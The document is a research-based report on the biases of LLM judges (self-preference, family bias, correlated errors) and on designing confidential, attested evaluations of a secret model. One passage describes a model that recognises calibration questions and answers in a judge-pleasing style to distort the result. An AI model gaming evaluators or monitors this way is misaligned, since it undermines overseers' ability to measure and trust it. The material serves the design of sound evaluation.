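*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), an early study by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, had language models compare their own texts with those of other models. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) reports that the bias found in that study was correlated with how well a judge could identify its own text. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early designs of this kind were flawed because a model competing against a much weaker one may choose its own text every time and be correct every time.

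One way to remove the flaw is to have different judges grade the same answer. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practicing physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, with the answers shown in random order and without names. For each answer, the researchers compared the rank given by the model that wrote it with the average rank given by the other seven. All eight models ranked the same text, so its quality cancels out of the comparison.

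How often a judge prefers its own answers can be a misleading measure of favoritism. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answers above the competing ones in 99.4% of comparisons, but the eight judges together also ranked its answers first more often than anyone else's, and it placed them only 0.97 positions higher than the outsiders did. Qwen 3.8 27B preferred its own answers in only 18.8% of comparisons, yet it still ranked them 0.32 positions higher than the outsiders did.

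*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows that estimates of a judge's bias toward its own model family can mislead if they ignore the quality of that family's answers. Four model families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) judged pairs of one another's answers, 9,312 judgments in all. Qwen's answers won 62.0% of the comparisons that Qwen judged and 54.4% of those that the other families judged. For Yi's answers, the figures were 49.7% and 42.1%. Both families therefore gained 7.6 points from their own judge. Comparing how each judge treated its own family with how it treated the others made Qwen look biased by 16 points and Yi look unbiased, because Qwen's answers were strong and Yi's were weak.

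Another method uses regression to account for quality. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected 5,364 answers from nine models. Three trained people rated each answer on six qualities, such as completeness and correctness, and the nine models then rated the same answers. The regression, in slightly simplified notation, is:

judge's score = α + δ_j + β_j × S + γ_j × own + λ_F × family + η_d + error

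S is the average human score for the answer. δ_j captures how generous judge j is to everyone, and β_j captures how closely its scores follow the human ones. "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, and "family" is 1 if a different model from the judge's family wrote it. α is a constant, and η_d adjusts for which of the six qualities is being scored. γ_j measures self-preference, which is how many more points the judge is expected to give its own answer than an unrelated model's answer with the same human score. λ_F measures family bias, which is the same difference for answers by other models in the judge's family.

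If the human raters miss a real difference in quality, the regression counts it as bias. Spiliopoulou and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with scores from unrelated judge models instead of humans and got similar results. The GPT and Claude judges favored their own families, while the Llama and Mistral judges did not.

The cleanest test uses tasks where a program can determine the right verdict. Pombal and colleagues used two such tests. One gives the model instructions that a program can check, such as using no commas. The other sets programming problems, and the judge has to decide from the code whether it would pass each hidden unit test. Their main measure is a ratio:

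self-preference ratio = false-pass rate on the judge's own outputs / average false-pass rate on the outputs of unrelated models

A ratio of 1 means the judge grades its own outputs no more leniently than those of other models. This design is the closest to the enclave because the judge grades one output at a time and passes or fails it on each criterion.

### How large the bias is and which way it runs

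All eight of Ansari and colleagues' judges favored their own answers. In a list of eight answers, a judge ranked its own an average of 1.22 positions higher than the outsiders did. The average for GPT-5.6 Sol was 2.94. In a second experiment with simulated doctor-patient conversations, the average across judges was between 0.53 and 0.62 positions. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so some judges may have been right to rank their own answers higher.

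Rankings don't translate directly into pass-or-fail marks. The same judges scored each answer from 0 to 5, and GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers 0.75 points less than the outsiders did, although it ranked them 2.22 positions higher. This can happen when a judge scores all answers strictly. The enclave grades only one model's answers, so the total combines the effects of favoritism and general strictness.

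Some judge models favor their own answers, and others are biased against them. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed 20 models pairs of answers that two other models had scored as almost equal. Each judge saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted only the cases in which it picked the same answer both times. They then subtracted a baseline, the rate at which the judge consistently picked a given answer when other models had written both. LongCat-Flash-Chat consistently chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%.

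Seven of the 20 judges did poorly at telling a clearly better answer from a worse one, so their results mean little. Of the other 13, six favored themselves, four favored others and three were close to neutral. Stronger models were not reliably fairer. The study's weak point is its definition of "equal quality", which rests on two models' scores. Human experts agreed with it on 79.8% of a sample that Yang and colleagues chose to be hard.

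Pombal and colleagues' results varied widely by task. On the simple instructions, the twelve judges had ratios between 0.98 and 1.47, and only two were clearly above 1. On the programming problems, the ratio was about 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6 for the open model gpt-oss-120B and 20 for GPT-5. But 97% of GPT-5's verdicts on these problems were correct, so its false-pass rate for other models' outputs was probably very low, and 20 times that rate can still mean a modest number of errors.

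A better programmer may also make subtler mistakes, which any judge would find harder to catch. To test this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the outputs by how often all twelve judges marked them correctly. GPT-5's ratio remained between 7 and 15 in the three groups of harder outputs, so subtle mistakes explain only part of the ratio.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was too lenient with its own code in one study and too hard on its own answers to everyday questions in the other. The parties to a test therefore have to measure a judge's bias on the kind of question the test will use, rather than look it up in a published ranking.

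### Familiar text and shared mistakes

A leading explanation is that judges favor text they find easy to predict. A language model assigns each token (a word or part of a word) a probability based on the text before it. Awuni and colleagues calculated these probabilities for the answers their judges had graded. The geometric mean probability per token was about 50% for answers from the judge's own model family and about 25% for answers from other families. Adding this difference to their regression reduced the coefficient for family bias by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. They do not claim that predictability causes 61% of the bias, because something else could make an answer both more predictable and better. Pombal and colleagues found that bias tracked output length and a judge's ability to recognize its own text more closely than it tracked predictability.

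Knowing which model wrote an answer seems to have little effect on a judge's bias. Ansari and colleagues repeated part of their study with the model's name attached to each answer, and the average bias fell from 1.24 to 1.15 positions. Hiding the names therefore does not prevent the bias, and may make it slightly worse. In an enclave, the program would not give the judge any names, but the judge would still see the style of the replies.

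A judge may also favor models whose training data is related to its own. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open model LLaVA-1.5, when scoring image captions, favored those written by two of its successors. The successors' developers had reused parts of LLaVA-1.5's training data or of data produced by later models in the same line. Pombal and colleagues cite a study in which judges favored models trained on data the judges had generated. Developers often train on text from other companies' models, so a secret model may be related in this way to models from other companies, and only its owner knows what it was trained on.

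A more worrying possibility is that related models make the same mistakes. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with known answers and found that much of the judges' preference for their own answers was justified, because stronger models wrote better answers. The unjustified preference persisted mainly where the judge did badly at the task. If the judge and the secret model both wrongly treat a reagent as stable at room temperature, the judge has no basis for failing an answer that relies on that error. A reference answer would guard against this.

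### Judges from different countries

In a test between rival states, each side may suspect the other country's judge models of favoring that country's models. The studies of family bias give only indirect evidence of this. Among the 13 capable judges in Yang and colleagues' study, those that favored themselves included Chinese models (LongCat, Qwen and DeepSeek) and American ones (Gemma and Grok). Hunyuan and Kimi from China and Claude and Llama from the United States favored others. In Awuni and colleagues' study, judges from the same family raised scores by 8.4 points for Gemma and 3.4 points for Llama, the two American families, and by 7.6 points each for Qwen and Yi, the two Chinese ones.

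So self-preference does not divide neatly by country. But a judge could be neutral about its own outputs and still favor its country's models as a group, and neither study grouped its results by country. Regrouping Awuni and colleagues' data would give only a weak answer, because it includes just two model families from each country.

Both studies also used mainly English text. A judge may find text in its developers' main language more predictable, and if predictability drives the bias, the same test could produce a different pattern in Chinese than in English. Rival states could easily check this by translating a set of public questions and having the same judges mark the replies in both languages.

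### A few points near the 60% line

Most of the published numbers come from judges that choose between answers. In the enclave, the judge grades one answer to each question, so bias would appear as extra false passes. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers, their judges named a different winner in 55.4% of pairs. Grading one answer at a time avoids this problem. Pombal and colleagues found much less self-preference when judges marked criteria than when they compared two outputs.

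Let w be the number of wrong answers, f the judge's false-pass rate for unrelated models, and r the ratio by which that rate rises for a relative. The relative then gains:

extra marks = (r − 1) × f × w

Suppose the secret model gives 230 right answers and 170 wrong ones, and the judge never fails a right answer. With a false-pass rate of 4%, an unrelated judge would pass about 7 of the wrong answers, so the model would score 237 and face no restrictions. If the judge is related to the secret model and r is 1.5, it would pass about 10, and the score would be 240, which is exactly the threshold.

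The two sides could correct the total for the judge's known error rates, but that would remove only part of the error, because the correction assumes equal error rates and family bias makes them unequal. If they had measured the 4% on unrelated models, the correction would lower the score of 240 to about 233, leaving three extra marks due to the relationship.

HealthBench allows a rougher estimate in points. Pombal and colleagues compared each judge's scores with the majority verdict of five judges from different families, then subtracted the judge's average leniency toward all models. The table shows how much each judge raised or lowered its own score, and what the same shift would do to a model with 230 right answers out of 400:

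| Judge marking its own outputs | Shift, in points out of 100 | Resulting marks out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +10.9 | 274 |
| GPT-5 | +4.6 | 249 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +1.5 | 236 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −2.1 | 222 |

The conversion is rough because HealthBench weights its criteria and has no pass mark. The median shift among the twelve judges was only about half a point, or two marks. But Pombal and colleagues note that the bias looks smaller than it is because the majority verdict included a judge from every family.

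A judge that grades a related model leniently harms that model's owner, so the evaluator has a reason to propose one. If the judge instead marks related models down, the evaluator is harmed, because a model with 245 right answers could avoid the restrictions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked down its own answers in Yang and colleagues' test.

The owner can also more easily find out which party a judge favors. It can run every candidate judge on its secret model's replies to public questions, then argue for the strictest. The evaluator can test the candidates only on models it has access to.

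### How much a reference answer helps

A reference answer should reduce the bias, but the direct evidence is mixed. Koyama and colleagues had 12 models caption 4,500 photographs and then score every caption twice, once with human-written captions as references and once without. All 12 favored their own captions both times. On a standardized scale where 0 means no preference, the references lowered GPT-4o's self-preference from 1.08 to 0.55 but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 1.84 to 2.64. Gemini gave a perfect score to one of its own captions that described a beekeeper who was not in the picture.

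A photograph has many good captions, so a reference caption leaves more room for judgment than the answer to a factual question. Pombal and colleagues' two tests are a better guide. Both used only objective criteria, but the bias was small for simple instructions and sometimes very large for code. The bias seems to depend on how hard it is to check the output against the criterion. Matching "add sodium chloride" to "raise the salt concentration" is easy, but judging whether a ten-step plan would work is hard, even with a reference plan for comparison.

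Judges make few errors on short answers, which also limits the bias. In *KCSAT-ML*, GPT-5 was more lenient than the exact rule on only about one reply in 200. Even if it were four times as lenient with a related model, a 400-question test would have about eight false passes. Eight marks could still decide a close case, but a fixed program could recheck many short answers. This limit doesn't apply to longer answers, because judges make many more errors on them.

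### What reduces the bias

Yang and colleagues had judges compare two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then decide by majority. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average in four strongly biased judges, without making them noticeably worse at spotting clearly better answers. Much of that average came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose self-preference fell by 69.9%, so the average reduction for the other three was less than 20%. Rubrics already split a judgment into parts, but Pombal and colleagues still found self-preference in rubric marking. It was slightly higher when the judge saw one criterion at a time than when it saw them all together.

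Studies differ on whether having the judge reason before it decides helps. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reports that long reasoning reduced the harmful kind of self-preference. Yang and colleagues found that reasoning sometimes made the bias slightly worse, and Pombal and colleagues saw no benefit from more reasoning on the instruction test. The favorable result comes from tasks with known answers, where a judge that works through the problem can discover that the answer it is grading is wrong. Reasoning may help less when the question is a matter of taste or the criterion is already easy to check.

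Changes to the rubric are easier to apply in an enclave. Pombal and colleagues found more self-preference on negative criteria, which cost the model points if its output meets them, than on positive ones. Self-preference was also higher on subjects such as communication than on accuracy. Dropping the criteria on which judges often disagreed reduced the bias. Before committing to its rubric, an evaluator could have several judges mark replies from public models, then rewrite any criteria they disagree on. When Ansari and colleagues removed the rubric on 100 questions, the average bias stayed about the same, at 1.26 positions.

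Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest estimating the bias and subtracting it from the scores. This works if the judge is as biased on new outputs as on the ones used for the estimate. For a secret model, the owner and the evaluator would first have to agree on which public models are closely enough related to stand in for it.

A vote among judges from several model families also reduces the bias. In Pombal and colleagues' instruction test, a five-family vote reduced but did not eliminate self-preference, with no loss of accuracy.

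### An experiment for confidential tests

None of these studies graded an unreleased model's answers to secret questions as pass or fail against reference answers. Researchers could gather most of the missing evidence with public models. They would collect replies from several model families to the kind of questions evaluators keep secret, and experts would mark the replies without knowing which model wrote them. Judge models from the same families would then mark each reply twice, with and without the reference answer. This would show how much more often a judge passes its own family's wrong answers than judges from other families do, and how much the reference answer helps.

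The remaining question is whether the secret model resembles its public relatives. The parties could measure that inside the enclave without anyone reading its replies:

1. Both sides agree on a large set of extra questions in the same field, with answers that a program can check, such as numbers.
2. The secret model answers each one in prose and ends with a final answer in a fixed format. The program marks the final answer, which gives the correct verdict.
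3. The proposed judge and several unrelated judges mark the same replies without seeing the program's verdict.
4. The enclave repeats steps 2 and 3 with public models from families unrelated to any of the judges.
5. For each judge, the enclave releases only the false-pass and false-fail rates on the secret model and on the public models.

Suppose that the proposed judge passes 9% of the secret model's wrong answers and the outside judges pass 5%, while on the public models the proposed judge passes 6% and the outside judges pass 5%. The proposed judge is one point more lenient in general, and the other three points are extra leniency toward the secret model. The same comparison would detect a judge that is too strict with a related model.

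The experiment would need many more questions than the test itself. It would take about 1,500 wrong answers in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a false-pass rate of 7.5% from one of 5%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. Fewer would be enough if both judges marked the same replies. A model that is right 58% of the time would have to answer about 3,600 questions to give 1,500 wrong answers. Machines can answer them quickly, but someone has to write them.

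The owner could also distort the result if its model recognizes the extra questions. The model could give wrong answers in a style that the judge tends to pass, which would make the judge look more lenient than it is and lead the parties to lower the final score by too much. Mixing the extra questions with the real ones in random order would make this harder. Questions that a program can check are easier to judge than long plans, so the results would probably understate the bias on the hardest part of the test. On a test with 170 wrong answers, each percentage point of special treatment is worth a little under two marks. The parties could agree beforehand how many points would disqualify the judge.

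## Choosing the judge model and proving which one ran

Before the parties can hold a judge to any limit on bias, they have to agree on which models to consider. In the 400-question case, the judge could come from five places:

| Candidate | Who can inspect it | Who could have shaped it | Capability beside the secret model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator's own model | Only the evaluator | The evaluator | Unknown until the test |
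| The owner's own model | Only the owner | The owner | Probably close, since both come from one developer |
| An open-weight model from a third party | Anyone | Its developer, and the developer of any model it builds on | Often weaker than a new, unreleased model |
| A model both sides train together | Both sides | Both sides, and the developer of the base model | Limited by the base model |
| A panel with a judge from each side | Each side inspects its own judge | Each side shapes one vote | Mixed |

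A closed judge would be a third secret in the enclave. If the evaluator loads its own model encrypted, the owner can compare the hash only with a value the evaluator supplied. The owner can confirm that the judge is the same one it tried out earlier, but not which model it is. The evaluator has the same problem if the owner supplies the judge.

An open-weight model avoids this, because both sides can download the weights, compute the hash and run the judge on as many replies as they like. The developer's name still doesn't establish who shaped the model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on the same multiple-choice questions. When Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although the researchers knew of no published link between the two.

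A recent open-weight candidate is Perplexity's Decider, one of two "decision models" that Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. A decision model reads a reply and a rubric and returns a probability for each permitted verdict, without writing any text. On students' chemistry answers, the Decider agreed with the teaching assistants' marks on 80.3% of criteria, compared with 76.1% to 79.2% for three commercial language models. Perplexity has disclosed the Decider's weights and training data, but it built it on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, so an American and a Chinese company both shaped it. Rival states might see this as an advantage, or they might object to either company's involvement.

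If the two sides trained a judge together, they would be following Britain and Norway, which built their information barrier jointly so that both understood it. Two rivals are unlikely to train a strong model from scratch for one test, so they would probably take an open model and train it further on replies that both sides had marked. The resulting judge would behave mostly like the base model. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, trained three small open models further on about 200 pairs of replies, and their average accuracy as judges rose only from 61.3% to 62.0%. Longer training would change the model more, but it would also give each side more chances to supply skewed examples.

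### How capable the judge has to be

A judge's ability matters most when it has no reference answer. Kim and colleagues marked other models against one model's own answers. This judge scored weaker models too high, because it accepted wrong answers that it shared, and stronger models too low, because it rejected right answers that it did not know. An owner with a very capable secret model would therefore gain from a weak judge. A reference answer should remove most of this effect, except on criteria that call for the judge's own expertise.

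A judge's similarity to the secret model matters as well as its strength. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) had nine judges mark free-text replies from 39 models without reference answers. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the replies from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama did better on a multiple-choice version of the same questions, with 51% right against 41%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjustment for accuracy. The parties should therefore compare the models' mistakes as well as their developers. The enclave could have the secret model and each candidate judge answer the same multiple-choice questions, then release one number per judge for how far their mistakes overlap beyond chance.

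### A procedure for picking one

The owner can try every open candidate on its secret model in private, and a selection procedure has to limit what it can do with that knowledge. The owner should also have committed to its weights before it sees the list, or it could train the model against the judges on it. The rest could run as follows:

1. **List.** Each side names two candidates and a neutral body names three. All seven must be files that both sides can download.
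2. **Veto.** Each side strikes two names without giving a reason. The sides exchange sealed lists and open them together, so neither can react to the other's choices.
3. **Test.** The remaining judges mark the same replies from public models, on the kind of question the test will use. Experts have already settled the right verdicts. Any judge that exceeds an agreed error rate drops out.
4. **Commit.** The sides fix the instructions, settings and software for every judge still on the list, and the evaluator commits to its secret rubric. After this, neither side can adapt anything to the judge that wins the draw.
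5. **Draw.** Each side picks a secret random number and commits to it. Both then open their numbers and add them, and the remainder after dividing by the number of judges selects one. Neither side can steer the result as long as the other picked at random.

The test in step 3 needs more items than it may seem. If a judge errs on 10% of replies, testing it on 200 replies measures that rate to within about four percentage points, and testing it on 1,000 measures it to within about two. The questions should also be new, in case older ones were in the judges' training data.

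Suppose that the secret model has 235 right answers and that the seven judges would give it 226, 230, 233, 238, 241, 244 and 251 marks. The owner, having tried them all, strikes the two most lenient. The evaluator has to guess, and happens to strike the two strictest. The judge is then drawn from those that would give 233, 238 and 241, so the model has a one-in-three chance of facing the restrictions. The parties could avoid leaving the result to chance by running all three remaining judges and taking the middle total, here 238, or by letting the judges vote on every question.

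### What the attestation has to cover

Both sides will want proof that the judge selected by the draw is the one that did the marking. A model's name is poor evidence. Rao and Callison-Burch used commercial judges under names without version dates and left the amount of reasoning at the vendors' defaults. For one judge, the service they used had not documented that default. This is common in research on commercial services, but if a score were disputed, nobody could show which judge had marked the test.

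In an enclave, the measurement (the hash that the chip signs) can cover the judge itself, but only if the software includes every part that affects a verdict:

| Part | What a silent change could do |
|---|---|
| Weights | Replace the judge with a retrained or weaker copy |
| Tokenizer, which cuts text into the units that a model reads | Garble a formula or a technical term before the judge reads it |
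| Instructions | Turn "accept equivalent answers" into "accept exact answers only" |
| Rubric and reference answers | Loosen or tighten a criterion after the parties have agreed on it |
| Sampling settings | Make the choice of words more random, or cut the judge off before it reaches a verdict |
| Inference software, which runs the model | Compress the weights further or round numbers differently, which can change verdicts |
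| Parser, which reads the verdict out of the judge's reply | Count unreadable verdicts as passes instead of fails |

The owner can recompute six of these hashes itself if the judge is an open model and the software is public. The rubric and reference answers are secret, so the owner can only check that their commitment matches the one it received when the parties signed.

A matching hash shows that the files in the enclave are, bit for bit, the files the parties approved, but it doesn't show how those files behave. The judge that could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones in Fiedler's biology test would have had a matching hash too. The parties therefore have to test a judge for fairness before they approve its hash, and even those tests may miss unwanted behavior carried in the model's weights.

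### The attested evaluation bundle

The closest published design to a confidential judge comes from public funding. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Kemal Bicakci of Istanbul Technical University describes an agency that scores grant applications with a language model and keeps the model and the rubric from the applicants. For each application, the enclave produces a signed record that he calls an "attested evaluation bundle". It contains:

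- a hash of the file that the applicant submitted, and a hash of the cleaned-up text after software has removed hidden characters, comments and other invisible content
- a hash of everything the model read, with the instructions and rubric placed before the application
- the measurement of the software, weights, rubric and instructions, with the chip's attestation
- the model's scores and reasons in full, and a hash of them
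- a timestamp from an outside authority.

Before accepting applications, the agency signs a manifest listing the approved hashes for the model, rubric, instructions and software. It stores the manifest in a public log where any edit leaves a trace, so it cannot secretly change its account of which model and rubric it approved. An auditor who has the bundle can compare the measurement with the manifest, and the first hash with the applicant's own file.

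Bicakci points out that an agency that maintains its own manifest has a conflict of interest, and he would prefer an independent custodian, such as a regulator or a standards body. Two rivals could do without one if both signed the manifest, each kept a copy, and any change required both signatures.

He claims only that attestation certifies that the approved model applied the approved rubric to the applicant's text, and that nobody altered the output afterwards. It "does not certify that the model made a good decision", he writes. He leaves that to audits of the model, tests for bias and a human panel that makes the final funding choice. In the 400-question case, the agreement provides for no panel between the score and the restrictions, so the parties have to check the quality of the judge's decisions before the test.

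The design would also need changes for a secret model. A grant auditor reads the scores and reasons, but here only the total may leave the enclave. The program could keep the 400 records inside and release a single commitment that covers them all. Bicakci runs the clean-up step outside the enclave on files that the agency already holds, but here it would have to run inside because the secret model's replies never leave. The attestation would then have to cover the clean-up code as an eighth part. That code deserves the same scrutiny as the judge, since deleting text from a reply can change the verdict.

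### What a panel of three judges adds

A panel gives each side a vote and should also reduce errors. Suppose that three judges each give a wrong verdict on 10% of questions, and that their errors are independent. The majority formula for three human experts then gives this error rate:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028

That is 2.8%, or about 11 wrong verdicts out of 400 instead of 40.

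However, language models' errors are correlated. Kim and colleagues found that when two of their 71 models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If the models had guessed at random among the wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. The most accurate models made the most similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models and warned that it could undermine juries of judge models.

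Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out what this costs a panel. Nine models from seven developers decided whether one sentence followed from another, on 1,000 items that 100 people had each labeled. His measure is the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as the panel:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Here k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always err together. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that figure above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The best single judge did about as well as the panel on this dataset and better on two others. Asking the judges to reason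 step by step made their errors more alike.

People disagree on many of those items, and the judges were older models. Panels have done better elsewhere. *SynthAVE* (2026), which checks labels for online shopping data, ran 21 judge configurations. Together they were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel beat every individual judge. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a judge from another family was worth more than giving the same judge another prompt. Li and colleagues found that their juries improved as they grew to about five to eight members, then got slightly worse.

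Hossain and colleagues tested three more recent models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on 400 pairs of replies. Each model picked the better reply 91% to 93% of the time. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would be wrong on about 1.8% of pairs. It was wrong on 6.7%, because the errors had a correlation of 0.56. When one model erred, another also erred 64% of the time.

Those results allow two rough corrections to the 2.8%. One assumes that the three judges behave as a single judge on 56% of questions and independently on the rest, which gives 0.56 × 0.1 + 0.44 × 0.028. The other assumes that the panel reduces errors by the same proportion as in the experiment, about one sixth:

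| Assumption | Wrong majority verdicts | Out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent judges | 2.8% | 11 |
| One judge in effect on 56% of questions | 6.8% | 27 |
| Same proportional reduction as in the experiment | about 8.4% | 33 |
| A single judge | 10% | 40 |

A panel may not even be more accurate than its average member. On a separate set of 300 pairs about safety, the same three judges were right 71% of the time on average, and their majority was right 68% of the time. The judges' errors overlap partly because some questions are hard for every strong model. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for that on the first set, the average correlation among all six of their leading models fell from about 0.47 to 0.28. The adjustment helps explain the errors but does not remove them from the score.

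These experiments mostly asked judges to compare or classify texts, while the enclave needs a verdict on each criterion of a rubric. Rao and Callison-Burch studied that task, comparing judges with humans on 5,003 verdicts. They expected the two decision models, which don't reason in words, to err in different places from ordinary language models. But where Jev, the other decision model, was most confident and wrong, the language models gave the same verdict 96.0% of the time. If the errors had been independent, they would have agreed about 50% of the time. The vendors' more expensive models made the same errors. Some of these may not be errors, because the human raters worked from different instructions and may have applied conventions that the judges never saw. That would be a reason to write such conventions into the rubric of a private test.

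### One judge from each side

Taking a judge from each side does little to make the errors independent. Among the leading models in Hossain and colleagues' study, the average correlation was 0.42 for judges from different companies and 0.40 for judges from the same company. Those companies were all American, but Kohli's panel included Chinese and European models. In that panel, the correlation between DeepSeek and the French model Mistral was 0.56, among the highest of all pairs, and removing either one made the panel slightly more independent.

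Correlated errors also make a two-judge panel look better than it is. If each judge is wrong on 10% of questions, the share on which both are wrong is:

both wrong = 0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9

With independent errors, the two judges would disagree on 72 of the 400 questions and both be wrong on 4. With an error correlation of 0.56, they would disagree on only 32 and both be wrong on 24. Human experts who saw only the disagreements would never see those 24, so they also need the random sample of answers on which the judges agree.

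If each side's judge leans toward its own side, a neutral third judge decides every doubtful question and the panel is no better than that judge. A panel's membership can also change the result when nobody has rigged it. Awuni and colleagues compared a balanced panel from four model families with panels in which one judge was related to one of the two models being compared, and the outcome changed in 18.5% of comparisons. They advise against letting a candidate's family dominate the panel, and recommend reporting how the result changes with the panel's membership. The enclave could do this by releasing only one extra bit, which shows whether all the judges' separate totals fall on the same side of 240.

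Weaker judges can make a panel's votes more independent. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the errors of small open models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the leading models. Adding five small judges to six leading ones raised the number of effective votes from 1.88 to 3.83 and the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. However, a panel of just three leading judges from different companies was more accurate, at 93.3%. Hossain and colleagues recommend choosing the voting method on a small set of examples with trusted answers, and about 100 were enough for their own tests. The parties could use the replies from step 3 of the selection procedure for this.

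### A judge both sides could accept

An open-weight model from a developer tied to neither side is the easiest judge for both sides to accept, if it has the reference answers and a strict format for its verdicts. Both sides can test it as much as they like, and the owner does not have to trust a hash that the evaluator supplied. If no open model can follow the rubric well enough, the parties could use a closed judge from a third company, but each would want to test it at length through an interface that the other side doesn't control.

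The judge should have low error rates, and its errors should balance at the threshold, because the owner cares about false passes and the evaluator about false fails. A model exactly at the threshold has 240 right answers and 160 wrong ones. If the judge passes 3% of the wrong answers and fails 2% of the right ones, it adds about five marks and removes about five, so neither side gains on average. The parties could agree on a limit for each error rate and for the difference between marks added and marks removed. They could then check these limits on public replies and, where a program can determine the right answer, on the secret model itself.

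Chance affects the total even with a balanced judge. With those error rates, the total would usually fall within about six marks of the true one. The parties could agree in advance that a score from 234 to 246 is inconclusive and goes to human experts.

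## Whether a secret answer key is right

Even a judge with low, balanced error rates marks each reply against the evaluator's reference answer. If that answer is wrong, the judge fails correct replies. Anyone can check the questions in a public test and object to mistakes. In the 400-question case, the model's owner can't do this because it never sees the questions, and the evaluator already believes its answers are correct.

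### Mistakes in well-known tests

The closest match to a secret test is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems written by experts. Epoch AI, the research institute that runs it, has made only 12 of the problems public. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, by May 2026 an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then checked the flags, and Epoch released a corrected version in June. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, or 42% of the original 350 in total. The changelog does not separate wrong answers from badly stated problems. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and reports that all scores rose while the ranking of models stayed similar.

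In coding tests, the answer key is a set of test programs. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks built from changes that programmers had already made to open-source software. In 2024, OpenAI chose them from 1,699 candidates after three engineers had reviewed each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked the faults they reported. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 tasks. It did not cover the other 362, so at least 16% of the full set had serious faults.

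These faults lay in the test programs and the task descriptions, not in wrong reference solutions. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced details that the description did not mention. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not ask for. One task described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests also covered two other bugs that the original programmers had fixed at the same time. A further 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

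OpenAI chose the tasks by looking at o3's failures, so the audit was bound to find tests that were too strict. It would rarely have included tests that were too weak, because those let wrong code pass.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit that did find weak tests in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the set). Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and no longer recommends the test. The engineers named weak tests as the most common issue in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

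A model can pass a faulty test. The best model passed 80.3% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks, so if 30% are broken, it passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these passes may come from weak tests, and others from the model guessing or remembering a requirement that the task leaves out. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning referred to the software's release notes. Keeping a test secret should prevent this kind of remembering.

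In 2025, FutureHouse, a research lab that builds AI for science, used human review and AI analysis to check reference answers in Humanity's Last Exam against the published literature. It found that about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers were incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The experts who originally reviewed the questions had spent only a few minutes on each and did not have to check the answers fully.

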